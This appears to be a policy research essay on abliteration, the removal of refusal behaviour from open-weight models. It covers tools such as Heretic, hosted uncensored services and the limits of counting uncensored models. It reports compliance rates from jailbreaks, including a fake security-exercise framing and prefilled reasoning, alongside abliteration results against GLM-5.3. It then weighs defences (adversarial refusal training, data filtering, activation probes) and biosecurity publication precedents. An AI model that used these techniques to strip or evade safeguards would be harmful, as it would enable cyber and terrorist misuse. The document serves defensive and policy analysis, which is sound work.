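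Automated tools such as Heretic lowered the skill needed to remove a model's refusals. The security company Alice found that Heretic had become more popular on the code-sharing site GitHub since February 2026, nearly two years after Arditi and colleagues described their method.

Even with such a tool, a large model needs expensive hardware. Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that the weights of GLM-5.3 fill 141 files and require data-centre equipment. Customers of the start-up Abliteration don't need their own. Wright reports that the company edited GLM-5.3, launched the result at the end of August 2026 and advertised it for "offensive cyber" work. According to Famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), it doesn't offer the edited weights for download but sells access to a model it runs itself. Selling such access was a recent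 development. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many developers' models.

A paid service is more convenient than a download, but it also restores some control. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to a model. A company that hosts an edited model controls its customers' access. Abliteration already sets a few limits, and told Wright that its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. A government could require such a company to do more, though criminals could then switch to a downloaded copy or a service in another country.

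### Counting models and counting use

A total of 6,000 models doesn't show how many people removed a model's safeguards, or how many of the results are used. The totals are also hard to compare. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face stores models, in September 2025, and Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July 2026. The number may not have fallen, because Stokel-Walker's figure covers three labels, while Sokhansanj used 18 search terms, including "roleplay", which could describe a model made for interactive fiction.

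Many entries are also copies. If one person edits a model and another uploads it in five compressed formats, Hugging Face may list six models, although only one person has removed any safeguards. One account held 1,593 of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data, or 18.5%, and several of the largest accounts appear to belong to people who convert and upload models in bulk. Nearly half of the repositories held compressed versions, but these accounted for about a tenth of the downloads.

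Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models. For comparison, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Uncensored models made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the platform. Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads and 20 accounts received 85.8%, so the typical uncensored model probably has few users. Downloads are also an imprecise measure of users, because someone who rents a new cloud machine every day may download the same model each time, and one person can download a model once and pass it to many others.

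Most of the models are small. The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good gaming computer. A model of that size is private and costs little to run, but it is far less capable than something like GLM-5.3. Counting stripped models gives the same weight to one that can barely write working code as to one that can attack a browser.

But the labels are mostly accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and to five unmodified ones. The modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. GPT-5 classified the answers. Sokhansanj checked 300 of them by hand and in 99.7% of cases agreed with GPT-5 about whether the model had complied. Larger models weren't consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

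Abliteration was only one of the techniques behind these results. Some of the most compliant models combined it with further fine-tuning, and the most compliant was a merge, which combines the weights of several models. The 80.0% therefore measures what people who modify models can do with all their techniques, including those that don't rely on the refusal finding.

### How often models comply

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported on a pilot of a benchmark for terrorist misuse. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had listed. Testers gave harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. They framed each request in three ways: with a stated intention to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research. The models had one chance to answer, and the testers used no jailbreaks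 or follow-up questions.

Two of the 27 were open-weight models that outsiders had stripped of their safeguards. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%. Across the pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway.

The framing of a request also made a large difference. When the testers replaced a stated harmful purpose with a claim to be doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request stayed the same. Anyone can tell this lie, without money, skill or access to weights. A persistent liar might do better still. If every new attempt had an independent 42% chance of success, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeded would be

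1 − 0.58³ ≈ 0.80

The real figure is probably lower, because a model that has refused a request once is more likely to refuse a similar one. Even so, the pilot's single attempts probably understate what prompts can achieve, and therefore overstate the advantage of a model with its refusals removed.

The pilot shows that a stripped model is considerably more compliant than an ordinary one given a plausible excuse. Its two stripped models can't represent thousands of others, though Sokhansanj's larger sample suggests the same thing. The pilot also doesn't show what the refusal finding added, since an attacker could have got a similar result by fine-tuning.

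In September 2026, Anthropic tried several attacks on one model, GLM-5.3, which allows a closer comparison. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk gives the results for each technique, with 50 trials per variant.

| Technique | What the attacker needs | How often GLM-5.3 complied |
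|---|---|---|
| Claiming that the task is a security exercise | The ability to send a prompt | 64% |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed | Control over the text the model continues | 92% |
| Abliteration | The weights, and enough computing power to edit them | 100% |

Writing the start of the model's reasoning requires no knowledge of how the model represents refusal, and it worked nearly as often as abliteration, with a difference of four trials in 50. For a single request to GLM-5.3, the refusal finding seems to have added little to what someone with the weights could already do. An edited model is still more useful over a long series of requests, because the user doesn't need a trick for each one. It can also be shared as a file, so people who download it don't have to do the editing themselves.

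None of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Claude refused the request that used the cover story, and outsiders can't use the other two techniques because Anthropic doesn't let them write the model's reasoning or download its weights. Vonk notes that this conclusion suits Anthropic commercially. The comparison still supports the narrower point that two of the three techniques depend on how much control the developer gives up.

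The edit was not especially cheap on a model this large. Anthropic's version took about 2,200 hours of processor time, worth roughly $4,400, though the company estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200 on fine-tuning in 2023, but on a different model, so these figures don't show that fine-tuning is cheaper. A fair comparison would apply both methods to GLM-5.3 until they produced equally compliant models. Still, the figures give no reason to assume that abliteration saves an attacker money on the models that matter most.

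Some open-weight models have few refusals to remove. The safety organisation SaferAI tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks with possible harmful uses. The unmodified model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test. Abliterating GLM-5.2 would have barely helped an attacker with tasks like these.

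The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help build cyberattacks, but that the model might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested.

### Competence and documented harm

A model that agrees to everything may still be unable to do what the user wants. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or about 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of such abilities, did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero. In a separate session, GLM-5.3 worked on a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.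 Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

GLM-5.3 got these abilities from Z.ai's training, not from abliteration, and anyone could use them once the company released the weights. Abliteration mattered because it removed most of the model's refusals without lowering its scores on the science questions that Anthropic used as a check. The 100% in the table is the share of simulated attacks that the abliterated model agreed to, while GLM-5.3 completed only about 12% of browser attacks on Chrome in separate tests.

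Vonk reports that CAISI's assessment put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models. CAISI gave it 61.1% on the same Chrome test, far above Anthropic's 12%, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. Both are reasonable measures of competence, but comparing them without accounting for the difference in scoring could lead someone to badly misjudge the danger.

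Other open-weight models are much less capable of attacks. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 of these browser tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. A Kimi K3 stripped of its refusals would refuse fewer requests for attacks than those closed models do with their safeguards on, but it would be less capable of carrying them out.

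A model with limited competence can still do harm. Sokhansanj describes researchers who used an uncensored model to produce basic malware, then improved the malware with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. Hunter told NPR that he worried less about the information these chatbots provide than about how they can encourage someone who is planning violence. A model can give that encouragement without special expertise.

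Evidence of actual harm is harder to connect to any particular method. Adam Hadley says Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which someone used AI to help with a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Those figures cover AI tools in general, and NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. To blame abliteration for a case, an investigator would have to show that the attacker used an abliterated model and could not have got the same help from an ordinary one.

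In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Stephen Casper and colleagues still treated the first major terrorist attack using AI as a future event in October 2026. They meant cyber, biological or chemical attacks, so this doesn't contradict Hadley's count of plots and deaths. On October 6, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

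A month without a public attribution is weak evidence of safety, because people run these models privately and a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. Prosecutions lag further behind, as Hadley points out, because they reflect what people did months or years earlier. The same lack of information also makes it hard to argue that publishing the refusal direction has caused serious harm. The tests show that stripped models comply and that a few are capable of serious attacks, but not how often anyone has used one to do something that would otherwise have failed.

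### Limiting distribution

Hugging Face is the obvious place to limit the spread of these models, since most people get them there. Its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker points out, a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for any of those purposes. The policy therefore doesn't clearly prohibit abliterated models, and Hugging Face has to decide which of them break it.

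In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other abliterated models by the same developer remained, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting conditions. Several other developers still offered models marketed for cyberattacks, and one claimed its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

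A rule based on how a model is marketed is easy to apply, but a developer can evade it by deleting the word "offensive" from the name and uploading the same weights again. A rule based on what a model does would be harder to evade, but the platform would have to test thousands of models. Sokhansanj evaluated only 20 because running all 8,608 was not feasible.

The concentration of downloads makes enforcement look more promising. If 20 accounts receive nearly 86% of downloads, Hugging Face could disrupt most downloads by acting against a few of those accounts, at least until someone uploaded the same files from new ones. Sokhansanj also found that far fewer people use the alternative sites, though the models' users might move there if Hugging Face became strict.

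Files can remain available after a platform removes them. The company Malspark found five repositories on Hugging Face with malicious files, most of them labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three were meant to trick AI agents into downloading and running a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, 2026, but on that day KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, with 173 downloads. The removal also left copies with anyone who had already downloaded the files. An abliterated model that thousands of people want and some consider legitimate would be harder for a platform to suppress than a trojan, which nobody would defend hosting.

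Removing edited models would also leave the original weights and the tools online. Someone who couldn't find an abliterated version of a small model could make one with Heretic, so strict hosting rules would mostly deter people unwilling to do even that. The rules might achieve more for the largest models, because an edit costs thousands of dollars and few people have the hardware to run the result. A company such as Abliteration is also easier to regulate than an anonymous account, since it has customers, an address and a product it can switch off.

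### Weights, tools and the finding

The largest share of the risk comes from releasing the weights, which makes abliteration possible and gives attackers the model's capabilities. Abliteration works in much the same way on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so the difference between the two models without their refusals comes from what Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to do.

The method is probably popular largely because tools made it easier to use. Libraries, tutorials and Heretic made it usable by hobbyists as well as researchers, and hosted services extended it to people without suitable hardware. The evidence for this is mostly timing, and because better open models arrived in the same years, it is impossible to say how much the tools contributed on their own.

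The finding itself made that packaging easier. A developer could have automated fine-tuning instead, but would have needed examples of harmful answers and a training run for each model, which is a drawback for someone who wants to process every new release. The uncensored models of 2023 support Nanda's guess that open models without refusals would have existed anyway, but they don't show that such models would have been as numerous or as easy to make.

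Arditi and colleagues gave determined attackers little they didn't already have, but they helped many less determined people remove safeguards or obtain a model without them. The claim that publication introduced no new risk was therefore too strong, though neither model counts nor compliance tests can show how many of those people wanted to do serious harm.

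## What defenders have gained from the same research

Arditi and colleagues hoped that publishing their method would push developers towards stronger safeguards. Once researchers knew that removing a direction could stop a model refusing, they could train a model to refuse without that direction and measure whether the training had worked. Several of these defences did well in their inventors' tests but much worse in independent ones. Interpretability has helped defenders more on closed models, where a company can read its own model's activations and outsiders can't change them.

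### Training refusals to survive removal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, removed the refusal direction from a model's activations during training and taught the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. In simplified form, the training minimises the sum of three terms, each averaged over the examples:

−p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)

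−(1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request)

−log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Here p is the probability that the researchers remove the direction for a given harmful request. The first term penalises the model if it can refuse only when the direction is present, and the last term discourages the model from refusing every request. The researchers recomputed the direction every four training steps because it shifts as the weights change.

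Before this training, removing the direction made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model give harmful answers to 53% of requests. Afterwards the figure was 10%, compared with 51% after ordinary refusal training on the same data. The defence also reduced the rate from 86% to 21% on Mistral and from 93% to 19% on Gemma, both 7-billion-parameter models. General-knowledge scores changed by less than one percentage point.

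The same study helped explain how jailbreak prompts work. Arditi and colleagues had shown that one adversarial string weakened the refusal direction in one model. Yu and colleagues examined four kinds of jailbreak on three models and found that all four moved the activations away from refusal. When they restored the direction to its usual strength, the attacks largely stopped working. This may be why their training also protected against jailbreak prompts. On Llama 3, the success rate of GCG, the automated prompt search, fell from 27% to 13%.

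*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that trains models to give longer refusals. Chat models usually refuse with a short stock phrase, and the researchers suspected that this concentrates the signal for refusal and makes it easy to remove. They used GPT-4o to write refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, each of which gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined to help and explained why. They then fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary requests with answers.

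After abliteration, the three models given defensive training still refused 91% to 97% of harmful questions, compared with 14% to 21% for the versions without it. The attack also did more damage to the defended models. It lowered the defended Llama 2 model's general-knowledge score from 46.4% to 41.8%, but lowered the ordinary version's score by less than one point. However, the largest of these models had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them only against the removal of a single direction.

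A more recent defence makes the direction itself harder to find. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, start from the fact that an attacker finds the direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests. If each request has a score along the direction, the separation between the two groups is

(average harmful score − average harmless score)² / (variance of harmful scores + variance of harmless scores)

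Suppose the averages are 7 and 1 and both variances are 2, so the separation is 36/4 = 9. If training moves the averages to 4 and 3 without changing the variances, the separation falls to 1/4. Brugere and colleagues train a model to reduce the separation while still refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The model then has to base its refusals on something that the attacker's comparison doesn't capture.

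On Qwen2.5 7B, the defence developed by Brugere and colleagues reduced the average harm score after direction removal from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the automated tool Heretic, it reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.17. They did not test it against fine-tuning, or against an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a new direction in the defended model. They describe the defence as a way to make attacks harder, not impossible.

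### Stronger tests

A low harm score can be misleading, because a model that produces nonsense also gives no harmful help. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) proposed a defence that hides the refusal signal behind random substitutes. When Brugere and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score after direction removal was 0.04, but only 54% of the model's responses were well-formed text. Truong's own tests showed modest gains, with refusal scores after abliteration rising by about 2 points on Llama 3 8B and 15 points on Gemma 2 9B.

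Brugere and colleagues used a score that combined harm with whether a model still gave coherent, direct answers, refused only when it should and kept its general knowledge. They compared their own defence with six published ones on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks. Each published defence gave at least one model a lower score than it had with no defence, and the defence from Yu and colleagues did so for five models.

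This is hard to reconcile with the drop from 53% to 10% that Yu and colleagues reported. Brugere and colleagues tested different models and retrained each defence with its published default settings, which may not have suited every model. They also had a competing defence to promote. Still, a developer would be unwise to rely on a defence that works only on the models its inventors chose.

Defences against fine-tuning have a similar history. In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a method called TAR produced safeguards that hundreds of steps of fine-tuning could not remove. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, later attacked a model that TAR's developers had released, searching for the settings that produced the highest harm score while preserving at least nine-tenths of the model's score on a knowledge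 test. TAR lowered the highest harm score from 0.88 to 0.76, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one.

Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack, nearly all of them fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models. For every model, including five to which other researchers had added defenses, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. One of those five used the original weights from Yu and colleagues, whose method was not designed to resist fine-tuning.

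Abliteration can also work on models with defences against fine-tuning. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a test in which it succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on such models, compared with 99% on an undefended model. Someone who has the weights can use either method, so a defence against only one gives little protection.

Some defences stop weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and a small share of harmful data, one well-tuned defence reduced the harm score on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could prevent accidental damage when a company adapts a model for its own use. It would do less against casual misuse, because people who can't break a defence themselves can download a copy of the model from someone who has.

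Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that their results could help an attacker choose a target. They published because practitioners would otherwise keep relying on defences that gave little protection, and they released none of the defended or attacked models. This is a good argument for publishing results about failed defences, since the attacks were already public and defenders were the people most likely to be misled.

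### Older and newer models

If developers had learned from the refusal finding, newer models might be harder to abliterate. The creator of a recent editing method had claimed that removing a direction works poorly on the latest models. Young tested this on five pairs of open models, each made up of an older and a newer release. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth were smaller.

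Young edited every model with several methods in Heretic, allowing 100 trials per method and limiting how much an edit could change the model's responses to harmless prompts. An automatic judge then counted how many harmful prompts each edited model still refused, out of 972 that Young had not used to choose the edits. The table gives the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

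| Pair | Before any edit | After removing directions (average of methods) | After an edit found by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

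After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 point lower to 37 points higher than their predecessors'. Not all of the increases show greater resistance to the edit. In the smaller Qwen pair, the newer model refused 17 points more often after the edit, but it had already refused 16 points more often before it. Olmo 3.1 is the clearest case of resistance to direction removal, because the two OLMo models had refused at almost the same rate beforehand.

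But an attacker needs only one method that works. Olmo 3.1 still refused 65% of the prompts after one direction-based edit, but only 11% after the edit found by optimisation. For each of the five newer models, at least one of Young's methods cut refusals to 18% or less. Some edited versions that others had already published refused even less often, including one of Olmo 3.1 (0.7% of the prompts) and one of Qwen3.8 (1.4%).

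The results are also noisy. Young ran each method only once on each of the larger models, and repeated runs on the small pair suggested that a difference of up to about 26 points for a single method could be due to chance. Only the OLMo increase after direction removal could be distinguished from this noise under both statistical models Young tried. The results also depended on the choice of prompts. Gemma's small increase came entirely from Young's own set of 200 requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer Gemma model refused less than the older one.

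The study also doesn't show why some models resisted. The two releases in a pair differ in design as well as in safety training. In the Gemma and OLMo models, for instance, a step after each component rescales its output, which makes direction-based edits incomplete. Young corrected one method for this, but the OLMo models still differed by 57 points on it. It isn't clear whether the developers used any of the published defences, so the study can't show what they gained from the refusal research. It does show that buyers and regulators can't assume a newer model is harder to abliterate.

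### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also rely less on refusals by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Abliteration would then remove the model's refusals, but the model would lack the knowledge to help. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could be useful for weapons.

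The researchers' stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand. But the attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would fare against an attacker with far more computing power.

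The test measured factual knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Another safeguard added after training helped, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find such text can read it themselves, so the model may add little.

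Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, built on filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge while training models on filtered data. To restore the performance of a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering suppresses a topic more strongly in larger language models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. These studies don't show that the trend continues to models the size of GLM-5.3.

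It is also difficult to filter a very large dataset well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as problems. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that removing whole documents can discard useful text along with the dangerous parts. Filtering is probably harder for cyberattacks than for biology. A coding model can do without most papers on viruses, but to fix a flaw in a browser it needs much of the same knowledge it would use to find one.

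Research on model internals helped make the case for filtering, though the refusal finding contributed little, since filtering doesn't depend on knowing how a model represents refusal. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a quotation from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" around abilities a model already has. If that is right, it makes sense to prevent a dangerous ability from forming instead of training the model to hide it.

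### Probes on closed models

Companies have measured clear benefits from reading their own models' activations, as with Google DeepMind's cheap probes for cyberattack requests and Anthropic's probe-based screening of all traffic. Google DeepMind's probes build on openly published methods. Kramár and colleagues trace the technique to 2016, when Alain and Bengio used probes to study what information a network holds at each layer. Later researchers applied probes to safety monitoring. McKenzie and colleagues used them to detect high-stakes conversations in 2025, and others, including researchers at Anthropic, proposed classifiers that save money by reusing a model's internal features. Publication therefore let Google DeepMind learn from a competitor's research on defence.

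Kramár and colleagues also credit Zou and colleagues' 2023 work, which found directions for harmfulness in a chat model before Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. The same research therefore contributed to both the attack and the monitors. But probing is much older than abliteration, and companies could have built these monitors even if Arditi and colleagues had kept their method private. Probes are good evidence for publishing interpretability research in general, but weaker evidence for publishing that result.

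Probes can also help a company investigate its own model's behaviour. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes detected deceptive intent. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* proposes using probes during training to notice harmful behaviour as it occurs, and testing whether a probe's score could guide the training itself. It doesn't establish how well its probes would work on a model that deliberately tries to avoid detection. A failure to detect such a model would matter most if developers had trained it on the probe's score.

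The cyber-misuse study has other limits. Another language model labelled the examples, and the researchers left unlabelled passages out of the evaluation, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that model's labels. The probe enforces one fixed policy on one model, and the researchers have not yet shown that it works on other deployed systems. A monitor for biological weapons would need its own training data, policy and tests.

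Google DeepMind has conceded that its techniques did little against attackers who adapted to them, which is a further reason not to rely on a probe alone. The company can at least retrain the probe when it learns of a new attack, without telling attackers what has changed.

### When a defence can be updated

A defence in weights that people have downloaded must resist every attack invented later. Suppose each new attack has an independent 20% chance of defeating it. After ten attacks, the defence has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of still holding. At the same odds, a company that hosts its model would also expect about two of the ten attacks to succeed, but it could repair the model after each one. If each repair took a month, its users could exploit those flaws for two months in total, while people with the downloaded model could use the first successful attack indefinitely.

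When a company hosts a model, publication is more likely to favour defence, provided the company hears about an attack in time and can repair the flaw. Outsiders can't apply a method like abliteration to weights they don't have, while the company can use published research on probes immediately. A business that runs an open-weight model for customers could also monitor its model with probes, because it has access to the activations, but this would not affect anyone running a separate copy.

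Publishing a new attack favours the attacker when people have already downloaded the model's weights. Defenders can apply what they learn only to later models, by filtering the training data or by testing the safeguards before release. Many developers may not be doing this testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing what their models could do once someone had removed the safeguards.

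## How journals and advisory boards handled dangerous biology papers

Prior review of AI papers is still mostly a proposal, but biologists have more than 20 years of experience with it. In 2003 a group of journal editors agreed on how to handle dangerous manuscripts, and in 2004 the United States government formed an advisory board that later reviewed some of the hardest cases. In the best-known disputes, researchers nearly always published their results in full, sometimes after a delay of several months.

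### Mousepox and the Fink report

In early 2001, Australian researchers published a study of mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. They had been looking for a contraceptive to control rodents, but one of their modified viruses killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could make smallpox deadlier in a similar way. That October, someone mailed anthrax to members of Congress and the media, and biologists came under pressure to think about security. George Poste, who chaired a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, called on biology to "lose its innocence" (Rappert, 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*).

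The mousepox paper came out two years before the editors' agreement. It isn't clear that withholding it would have achieved much. The Australian researchers have argued that earlier work by others had already indicated how to make viruses more lethal, and that their follow-up studies did so again but drew little notice. They have an interest in playing down the risk, but if they are right, the paper became notorious partly because of when it appeared.

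In February 2003, 32 journal editors urged their colleagues to withhold data that could help someone develop biological weapons, as Park reported in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. They agreed that an editor who thought a paper would do more harm than good should ask for changes or reject it. They offered no test for recognising such a paper, and conceded that "we cannot capture it with lists or definitions".

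*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a US National Research Council report, named seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they begin, such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread more easily. It is usually called the Fink report, after Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee that wrote it. The committee wanted early review because researchers have often described their results to colleagues and at conferences by the time they submit a paper. On publication, it preferred voluntary decisions by scientists and journals to government regulation.

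The Fink report led the government to create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board could recommend changes to a paper or advise against publishing it, but it could not stop anyone from publishing. Because nearly all biology could be misused in some way, the board also introduced the category of dual use research of concern to single out the small part that posed a serious threat.

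### The 1918 flu virus and botulinum in milk

The NSABB received its first two manuscripts in September 2005. One, for *Science*, described a reconstruction of the influenza virus that killed 40 to 50 million people from 1918 onwards. The other, for *Nature*, described some of the virus's genes. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that the *Science* paper's authors were advised during peer review to consult experts at three federal health bodies. The office of the US health secretary then raised concerns, and officials asked the board for its opinion.

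The board recommended publishing both papers. It asked the authors to say more about the benefits for public health and suggested an accompanying editorial. *Science* published its paper on October 7 with an editorial but without the requested changes. The whole review took less than six weeks. A week later, the journal's editor-in-chief, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to withhold a paper they considered "sensitive". He argued that the government should classify a paper if it was too dangerous to publish.

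Rappert points out that the 1918 papers followed a long line of funded and published research. Officials could have asked years earlier, when a refusal would have been easier to enforce, whether anyone should rebuild the virus. The work continued, and by 2014 researchers had caused new controversy by creating and then mutating a virus resembling the 1918 strain.

The second dispute of 2005 was over a paper by Wein and Liu that used a mathematical model to study a terrorist attack on the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) had accepted the paper and sent proofs to reporters under embargo when a senior health official wrote to object. The journal delayed publication while its representatives and the Academy's discussed the concerns with government officials. The dispute didn't go to the NSABB. The Academy's council decided to publish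 the paper as accepted, with a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts.

Reporters already had the paper by then, so withdrawing it would not have kept it fully secret. Editors came to treat the case as a model. Science Editor's *Editors Must Be Aware of Dual-Use Research* reports that when the NSABB met journal editors in January 2011, they discussed it as an example of how a review can end. The other options were to publish without comment, remove the harmful details or reject the paper.

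As of 2017, the National Academies counted only one serious biosecurity incident in the United States, the anthrax letters of 2001, so neither of the two decisions of 2005 had led to a known attack there. This is weak evidence that the decisions were right, because such attacks are so rare that a dangerous paper could easily go unused for 12 years.

### The bird flu papers

The NSABB recommended withholding results only once, in 2011, over two studies of H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

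In December 2011, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the conclusions but omit the mutations and the experimental details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board believed that the possible benefits, such as better vaccines or monitoring of wild birds, did not justify the risk of misuse. It also worried, though less at first, about accidents if other laboratories repeated the experiments.

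A group of 40 flu researchers then agreed to pause such experiments, and the moratorium lasted about a year. It gave governments time to consider what work to allow, but it couldn't settle what should happen to the results the two teams already had.

In February 2012, flu and public health experts heard unpublished information about the studies at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting. They recommended publishing both papers in full once the authors and authorities had dealt with security and public communication. The previous year, countries had agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, writes that both the WHO and the NSABB feared that restricting access to the results could endanger this agreement, which had taken years of debate.

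The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It recommended publishing Kawaoka's in full. It also voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, with further changes to the text. The board said new information had made the research look less immediately useful to an attacker and more useful for public health. *Nature* and *Science* published the revised papers, and Fouchier's appeared in June 2012.

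One board member disagreed strongly with how the board had reached this decision. In a letter to the NIH that leaked to the press, the member complained of a bias towards finding a solution and wrote that the discussion had been more about "how to get us out of this difficult situation" than about a rigorous comparison of risks and benefits. The member expected the same problem to return with the next dangerous paper.

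There were other reasons to doubt the review. A researcher who studied the case wrote for the American broadcaster PRI (2016) that key intelligence analysts had seen neither the manuscripts nor the board's deliberations. These were the people most likely to know whether any hostile group could use the results. Harris also points out that the NIH funds and staffs the board and sponsors much of the research it reviews. None of this proves the reversal was wrong, since the first, unanimous vote had the same weaknesses.

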